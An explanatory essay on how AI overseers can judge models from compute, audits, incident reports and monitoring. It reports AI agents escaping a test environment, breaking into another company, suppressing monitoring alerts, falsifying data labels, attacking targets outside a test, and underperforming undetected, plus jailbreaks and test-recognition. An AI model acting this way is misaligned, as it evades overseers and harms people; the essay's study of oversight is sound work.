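# Overseeing AI Without Testing or Reading the Model: What Other Signals Can Show

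## What an overseer can know about an AI system, and from where

AI oversight means watching AI developers from outside and restraining them where necessary. The overseer may be a regulator, a court, a legislature, an auditor or a treaty body. It mostly oversees large AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers (the weights) adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies release these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The overseer eventually has to allow, restrict or stop such a system, usually knowing much less about it than the developer does.

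Many people think nobody can make this decision responsibly without testing the model or reading its internal workings. Others think an overseer can learn a good deal from evidence outside the model, such as the chips a company runs, the records it keeps and the accidents it has.

### Two decisions from 2026

The United States government restricted a model in June 2026 because of a test. Anthropic, an AI company, had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon then told the government that it had found a jailbreak, or way around the model's safeguards. The resulting export ban covered all use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled customer access to both Fable and Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Anthropic called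 the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported workaround more than 99% of the time (Nextgov, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The two sides were arguing over whether the test had shown that Fable 5 would point out exploitable software flaws to someone who asked in the right way, and over how much that mattered.

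California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on accounts of events rather than test scores when he sued OpenAI in November. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

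European law allows for both sorts of evidence. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate", and the article does not require an evaluation for that request.

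*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's law for the most advanced models, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responds by letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and by having government bodies check. Checking takes staff and money. The federal office that assesses new models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

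### Oversight is not control

Oversight is worth distinguishing from control, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. Examples are a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to contain a system) and a person who must approve each action. They use "oversight" for activities that either happen after the fact or belong to policy and governance. These activities detect failures, get them repaired, and give companies a reason to avoid future ones.

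An overseer can prevent harm only if somebody has a control that works. The Commerce Department could order a restriction on Fable 5, but only Anthropic could train the filter. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release, as oversight rather than control, because finding a weakness does not fix it.

They argue that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. An auditor who reads through logs achieves nothing if the audit cannot establish what happened. Further review may catch an error that a reviewer missed through ordinary fallibility, but it does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to find that type of error at all. They also warn that after-the-fact methods cannot by themselves prevent a loss of control over an AI system. What follows therefore covers what an overseer can find out, which is a narrower question than whether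 anyone can control a dangerous system.

### Evidence from the model and evidence from around it

Model-level assurance is evidence about safety from testing a model or reading its internals. The tests include evaluations, which give the model tasks and score what it does, and red-teaming. Amazon's work on Fable 5, for example, involved sending the model requests and examining its responses.

Reading the internals belongs to the field of interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network as it works. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when text or images concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. Researchers hope to find patterns that accompany deception or hidden aims in the same way.

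A non-model signal is evidence about an AI system or its developer that requires neither of these things. Such signals fall into five families.

Compute accounting means measuring and checking how much computing power a developer has and how much it uses to train or run models. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Suppose a company's chips have run at full load for three months, but the company declares a training run that would have occupied them for only three weeks. Even without examining a model, the overseer would know to ask what else the chips were doing.

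In a process audit, an independent party uses records, interviews and inspection to check how a developer builds, secures, tests and releases its systems. The auditor might compare the list of employees who have permission to copy a model's weights with the list of those who did. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

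Incident reports cover events in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses, in which it acted outside its authorised limits without causing harm. OpenAI's count of lost agents is an example. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026.

Deployment monitoring means observing what AI systems do in actual use, through logs, automated classifiers (programs that flag suspicious activity) and reports from the people affected. For example, a shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds might see in its logs that the agent has started to approve refunds above its limit.

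The last family is developer conduct, meaning what a developer does, discloses, promises and retracts, and how it treats staff and investigators. Bonta's complaint also uses this kind of evidence, comparing OpenAI's public promises about safety with its record and alleging that the promises are deceptive. Nothing in OpenAI's response to the suit suggests that it accepts this allegation.

Other writers divide the field differently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the monitoring of computing power from everything else, which puts model evaluations in the same list as inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, group whistleblower protections with third-party evaluations as ways to increase transparency. Both groupings suit their purposes, but neither isolates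 what an overseer could still learn without a usable test or a view of the model's internals.

### Where the line blurs

Audits are hard to classify because they can combine testing the model with other ways of gathering evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers' "systems and practices" and verification of their safety and security claims, both based on deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor may well both test a model and interview the security team. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise recommends that outside assessors working within a company examine at least three things: how it monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend.

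ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under these agreements, assessors may receive model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at various stages of training), source code, monitoring systems and documents, and may talk with staff. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs. METR will look at both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

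It seems best to classify individual pieces of evidence rather than the institutions that produce them. A single METR report, for example, could contain both model-level assurance, such as the results of testing a checkpoint, and a non-model signal, such as a finding that nobody answered an alarm for two days.

Of the signals available without testing or reading the model, written reasoning is the hardest to classify. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps while the system is in use. This counts as deployment monitoring because it requires no test and no access to the network's internals. But anyone who relies on the text assumes that it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is an assumption about the model's inner workings.

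### How an outside signal can carry information

An overseer can learn about an AI system from a signal without understanding how the system works, just as a householder can learn of a fire from a smoke alarm without understanding combustion. The signal only has to occur more often when there is a problem than when there is none. A calculation with invented figures shows how much the overseer can learn.

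Suppose an overseer starts with a 5% chance that a system has a serious problem. A signal, such as a formal complaint from the developer's own safety staff, appears in 60% of cases with a problem and 10% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 have a problem and 950 do not. The signal appears for 30 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, or 125 in total. An overseer who sees the signal should therefore put the chance of a problem at 30 in 125, or 24%. The signal does not appear for the other 875 systems, and 20 of those have a problem, so its absence lowers the chance to about 2.3%.

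The likelihood ratio determines how far a signal shifts the odds of a problem. It is how much more probable the signal is if there is a problem than if there is none, which here is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 6 gives new odds of 6 to 19, which is again 24%. A second signal of equal strength would raise the chance to about 65%, provided that it was independent of the first. A newspaper story drawn from a staff complaint is not independent of the complaint, so the two count as one signal.

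At 24%, about three in four alarms are still false. That might be enough to justify an inquiry but far from enough to justify a recall, depending on how much harm each mistake would do.

If the company pressures its staff to stay quiet, or a capable system hides the evidence, the signal might appear in only 10% of bad cases. It is then as common in bad cases as in good ones, so the ratio is 1. Of the 1,000 systems, 100 show the signal and 5 of those have a problem, while 900 don't show it and 45 of those have a problem. The chance of a problem is 5% either way, so the signal provides no information. An overseer who doesn't know about the hiding is worse off than one with no signal, because they will keep taking the signal's absence to mean a 2.3% chance of a problem. The same arithmetic applies to evaluations, where a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test also pushes the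 ratio towards 1.

### What to ask of any signal

In practice, no overseer has these percentages, so it has to judge roughly how good a signal is from how it is produced. An overseer can make most of that judgment by asking four questions: who produces the signal, when it arrives, who could falsify it, and whether interpreting it requires knowing what the model can do.

The producer's position affects both percentages. OpenAI supplied the count of more than 80 lost agents, and a company decides how hard to look for such events and what counts as one. Amazon supplied the finding about Fable 5. It is an outside firm, but it also works with Anthropic on a restricted-access programme. An overseer that knows where a signal came from can at least ask what the producer stood to gain or lose from it.

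An overseer's options depend on when evidence arrives. Evidence can help the overseer decide whether to permit a release only if it arrives beforehand. After that, it can support only a restriction, a recall or a penalty. The reporting lag is the time between an event and when the overseer learns of it. How much lag an overseer can tolerate depends on whether anyone can still undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, where a bank can reverse a transfer if it catches it in time.

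Someone other than the person who produces a signal can sometimes falsify it. For example, a manager may edit an engineer's report before it leaves the company. An AI agent may also be able to tamper with the signals used to monitor it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Signals differ in how much an overseer must know to interpret them. An overseer who does not know what the model can do can still read an electricity bill, or notice in June that a company has not published the safety report it promised for March. Judging the Fable 5 jailbreak required more knowledge, because its seriousness depended on what the model would then do and whether rival models would do the same. Logs fall between these cases. An overseer can see from a log that an agent opened a file it had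 no permission to open. But if the log shows the agent rewriting part of a complex program, the overseer may be unable to tell what the change does. Manheim and Homewood point out that even the program's own developers very often do not understand the effects of such changes.

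## The case that institutions are blind without evaluations or interpretability

The belief that an overseer must test or read the model usually starts from how companies make models. A model's abilities emerge in training, and the developer discovers them afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict or easily explain the exact structure that results. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he is admitting ignorance about his own company's product. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

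Stated as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two models built with the same computing power and by the same process can differ in what they are able to do and in what they will do.
2. A dangerous ability or tendency can stay out of sight until someone uses it, or until the model acts on it.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harm, so evidence that arrives with the harm arrives too late.
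4. Therefore an overseer who wants to prevent such harm needs measurements of the model itself, taken beforehand.

Nearly identical models can behave differently. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers changed greatly, though its training had not. In another Anthropic experiment, which Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to identify it. But in both cases someone had altered the model, and a good enough record of the work would have shown the change. The argument that institutions are blind depends on differences that the records would not explain.

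According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, Astra can control the wording of its written reasoning far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the report, even though it has better records of that training than any auditor is likely to see.

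Jailbreaks are the simplest example of a hidden problem, because a developer can discover one only by trying things until one works. Deceit is harder to detect, since a deceitful model would adjust the behaviour that an evaluator observes. Amodei compares testing for it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. This is why he wants interpretability as well as tests. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further. They cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Casper and colleagues, which argues that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, where an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs.

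Some incidents could cause irreversible harm, such as a thief copying a model's weights or a model escaping the environment meant to contain it. Governments also want early warning. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in December 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, was building the capability to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact" (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*).

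If a model could do harm before its release, though, testing the finished model is also too late. Barnett and Thiergart write that developers instead plan to look in current models for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors do come first, and if enough training separates them from the dangerous ability for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has a method for predicting how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

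### Nothing, or too little?

One could conclude from these premises that an overseer without model-level assurance knows nothing about a system's dangers. Two weaker conclusions are that it knows too little to permit the system, or too little to write precise rules. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

Anyone, including an overseer, could learn something from Hugging Face's report of the July break-in without testing OpenAI's model. Evaluators also depend on such reports. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI designed one of its tests of Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects, and it called information from earlier incidents "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour".

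Amodei, too, thinks outsiders know something. He argued in 2025 that it was too early for the law to require an "AI MRI", his name for a full scan of a model's internals, because nobody could yet say what such a law should require. In the meantime, he wanted the law to make companies disclose their safety and security practices, partly so that outsiders could see which companies were behaving more responsibly.

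The claim about permission is much stronger. To permit a system, an overseer needs evidence that a danger is absent, and a dangerous system that hasn't yet caused harm can look a lot like a safe one. A company with tidy records, no incidents and cooperative staff might still have trained a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and nobody, including the company, would know until someone asked the model for that help.

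Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a simple way to write the decision down. Call the decision D and the evidence E. An organisation should act only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf is how confident the evidence entitles it to be that the decision is justified, and τ is a bar it sets in advance, higher where a mistake would do more harm. One can grant that chip counts and incident reports raise confidence and still hold that they never raise it above the bar for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

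Srivastava and Sah's own example doesn't quite favour model tests, though. Two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced it through a randomised rollout, so it can compare the model with the previous standard of care. It also logs when doctors override the model and watches for drift. The second has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model. Both hospitals have the same model and score, so the difference comes from evidence around the model. Measuring the model may be necessary for permission, but here it is clearly not enough (and some writers deny that safety is a property of models at all).

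An overseer whose evidence falls short of the required standard can still refuse approval, wait, or demand extra safeguards. Ignorance is a much greater obstacle to permitting a system than to forbidding one. But an overseer who refuses out of ignorance will block safe systems along with dangerous ones.

The claim about precise rules is based on a comparison with pollution control. Regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars because they had the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road and makes the measurement repeatable. Emissions trading likewise depends on continuous measurement of emissions from factories and power stations. AI has no equivalent yet, so developers largely decide how to measure their own systems, and a regulator struggles to compare the results.

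This seems right for rules that limit a model's capabilities. A ban on models that can break into well-defended networks is hard to enforce if nobody agrees on how to test for that ability. But a law can also require a company to report an incident within a set number of days, or to take on extra duties above a set amount of training compute, and an overseer can check either without measuring the model.

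The comparison with cars also has a weakness, because Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions during it. The same cars polluted far more on the road.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested.

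Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo used six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. OpenAI reports that in one of these, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for Sol. On its face, this is a very large improvement.

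But Astra expressed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI ran into the same difficulty with Astra, a model that behaved badly. AISI simulated a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It wanted to know whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so the test put no real system at risk. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. AISI later published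 a rate of 29.2% for completed supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security. The 29.2% and the 60 in 499 may well measure different things.

Astra's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI could not rule this out. But a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated is not very reassuring because, as AISI pointed out, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped in earlier security incidents.

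OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by making the test look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both Astra and Sol write a new ending. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time for Astra, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

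Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness the models expressed doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Awareness they did not write down could still explain it, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol.

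A model could also hide an ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, Astra did so without being detected, even by monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance. Underperforming on request is different from choosing to, but an evaluator would have trouble telling from a low score alone whether the model had tried.

### What the scores leave out

A model can't fake success on a test of ability by behaving nicely. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, and Sol in none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A chip count or a company record probably would not have shown this so clearly.

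AISI says the result shows the models' minimum capabilities and suspects that the real ones are higher. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI published the result in December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so evidence from tests can also arrive late. In this case the danger was already known, because OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical for cyber risk.

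A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators use proxies for dangerous tasks. If a model fails a proxy task, the evaluator has to assume that it could not do the dangerous task another way, and that nobody could have gotten it to perform better. For misuse by people, evaluators might justify these assumptions by learning as much as the likely attackers know. For a model acting by itself, Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify them in 2024, because the model might find a method that no human had considered.

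Some dangers hardly appear in the standard tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

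Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, repeats this finding but overstates it by applying it to all public benchmarks. The six benchmarks included general ones, such as the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and two safety benchmarks, one on social bias and one on truthfulness. Specialised tests of sabotage also exist. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Still, a developer's usual table of benchmark scores is the wrong place to look for evidence about loss of control.

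Caban argues that errors in an evaluation multiply. Suppose the tasks in a test capture 70% of what the evaluator means to measure, the simulated users capture 80%, and the scoring captures 75%. The result then captures at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of what the evaluator wanted. He offers this as a rule of thumb, and he could not put a number on the scoring step for any of the benchmarks he examined. But he cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

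Evaluators also complain that they have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra and then gave it four. According to a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Several evaluators doubted that more time would be enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that adding tools and other agents introduces so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

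### How far interpretability reaches

Interpretability might avoid some of this, because examining a model's internals doesn't require trusting its behaviour. Amodei wants interpretability to be an independent check, and warns developers against training models directly on its results because that would destroy its independence.

By April 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's. He bet that a reliable "MRI" for AI models would arrive within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027.

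In Anthropic's experiment, several teams found the planted flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But they knew there was something to find. An overseer deciding on a release doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and has the harder job of establishing that nothing serious is there. Interpretability has advanced since Amodei wrote, but in September 2026 OpenAI still listed monitoring internal activity among the methods it was investigating.

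### Do weak instruments call for better ones?

Many defenders of model-level assurance accept these criticisms but argue that the tools should be improved. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen, despite his doubts, thinks evaluators now have fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. AISI believes it can scale up its methods substantially. Amodei would use chip export controls to give interpretability a year or two more to mature.

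This is a persuasive case for spending more on evaluation, but it supports the claim about permission less well. Suppose an overseer starts with a 5% chance that a system has a serious problem and will permit the system only if the chance falls to 0.1%. Even if every safe system passes the test, a pass is enough for permission only if dangerous systems pass less than 2% of the time. Suppose also that dangerous systems recognise the test half the time and pass whenever they do, while the test catches all the others. Of 1,000 systems, 950 safe ones and 25 dangerous ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 2.6%. In the earlier example, which also used invented figures, the absence of a complaint from safety staff alone lowered it to 2.3%.

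Anyone who thinks that outside signals leave an overseer too ignorant to permit a powerful system should probably think the same about today's tests. Barnett and Thiergart accept this conclusion. They would have developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, submit the justifications to outside experts, and halt development if those justifications are inadequate. They would keep running the tests in the meantime, but would not let anyone cite them as proof of safety. An overseer who finds a halt too drastic has to accept a lower standard of evidence, which audits and incident reports may also help to meet.

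### What would settle it

Researchers could check the claim about permission against past releases. One group of forecasters would get everything outsiders knew about a developer's compute, audits, incidents and conduct on the day of each release. A second group would get only the evaluation and interpretability results, and a third would get both. Each group would estimate the chance of a serious incident within a year. If the third group did no better than the first, overseers were not blind without the evaluation and interpretability results. They were blind if those results could separate the systems that went wrong from the rest and the outside evidence could not. This check would be difficult because few systems have gone wrong, and because an accurate test will look like a false alarm if the developer responds to a bad result by adding safeguards that prevent an incident.

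The premise about identical processes is easier to check, at least on smaller models. A developer could train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the resulting models' dangerous abilities and tendencies. Large differences would mean that even perfect records of compute and process leave out something important. If the differences were small, such records would be more useful than the argument implies.

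Model-level assurance needs its own trial. Anthropic's planted-flaw experiment would be a good basis if the organisers trained some models to hide their flaws, left others sound, and did not tell the teams which were which. The most important result would be the share of flawed models that the teams passed as safe, which would have to be below 2% for the overseer with the 0.1% bar.

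## The case that firms, systems and physical inputs can be overseen directly

Some writers think overseers should look beyond the model instead of waiting for a better test of it, but they disagree about where to look. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would look at how people use a system. Dean Ball, who later worked on science policy at the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would look at the company that builds it. Advocates of compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the hardware it needs, would look at the chips. All of them would keep model tests but rely on them less.

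### What a model can't know about an email

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model is safe usually depends on who is using it and for what. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a malicious file.

Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes such an attack. An attacker trying to break into a large company might use AI to scan social media, find employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a tailored message, and then use the passwords they enter. The message may only mention a close deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown, and the plan connecting the steps is in the attacker's own software. Because the message itself can look ordinary,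 a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Testing a model does little to show whether criminals will use it for phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models can write persuasive phishing emails. But every capable model can do this, so the result doesn't distinguish the models criminals will use from the rest.

They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen people's attempts to buy materials and equipment. They would keep red-teaming, but use it as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would have outsiders do it, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit to releasing it.

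Safety engineers have long assessed products in the setting where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. For use in a care home, its makers would need to limit the force it uses on frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near. A car-industry standard allows engineers to analyse a component apart from any vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have one on an axle or one at each wheel, and a general-purpose model has many more possible uses.

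Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the place where people use it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling one out don't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, and researchers can sensibly study a model to measure how often it gives wrong answers about an election. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too, but a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether anyone consented. They then reclassified these images as an example of their rule, though they added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudes.

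That correction largely supports O'Keefe's position. A developer may be right to put the safeguard in the model even if the model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as long as little is lost by refusing the harmless ones. The original argument then holds only for ordinary abilities with many good uses, such as writing emails, where neither a test nor a refusal helps an overseer much.

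The argument is weaker for rare abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little to the existing risk from automated searches for software flaws. By May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accepted that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" and could put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. They still preferred strengthening those targets to restricting models. But someone deciding how urgently to strengthen a hospital's network would want to know how the latest model performed in a test.

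It is even weaker for models that cause trouble by themselves. The 2024 essay is mostly about misuse by people, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their view to misaligned systems. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They also expected organisations to give a system important work only after it had done well at less important work. For example, if a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they put it in charge of anything.

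The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this picture, arguing that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such reassurances moot. Even if that forecast is wrong, gradual promotion works only if behaviour on small tasks predicts behaviour on large ones, and a deceitful system would behave well on the small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", but one of the advantages they count on is that defenders can examine the system's internals, so they too rely partly on interpretability for this risk.

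OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a criminal using them. A better-sealed test environment might have stopped them, so context did matter. But to build one, someone would have needed a reason to expect the agents to attempt a break-in.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against regulating either models or their uses, though a legislature might decide to regulate uses if safety depends on use. Its main concern is the trigger, the condition that brings somebody under a law.

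Their example of a model-based trigger is the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that threshold, and most of the bill's supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it reasoned at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

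Legislators could instead write into the law a specific dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer could then avoid coverage by not looking for that property.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might have a very capable agent that knows no secrets about making pathogens and a much weaker model that knows some. Each might look acceptable by itself, but together they would be dangerous. A developer might also let a foreign spy steal a training method, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such theft.

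On regulating uses, Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required many businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about people's access to jobs, loans and services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm there decides who sees the ad. Users are also badly placed to deal with a deceptive model, because the tendency to deceive forms in training and they may be the ones it deceives.

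Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a developer's spending to decide whether a law covers it. The law might apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company might try to stay under the threshold by spreading its costs among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one. The attempt would also be fairly obvious, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

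At a minimum, a covered company would have to disclose how it trains and tests its systems, guards against disloyal insiders, and monitors its most important internal deployments. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear power regulation, with site licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, and say they might disagree with each other about which is best.

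The company is a convenient unit to oversee. If a law requires a report on every new model, somebody has to decide whether a retrained model, or two old models joined together, counts as new. A law can avoid that question by requiring the company to report at regular intervals and to give notice of any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

American law already treats banks differently from drug companies. A drug company needs permission to sell a particular drug, and the drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale because of something the company does. But a bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking, because developers keep changing and running their systems while attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them.

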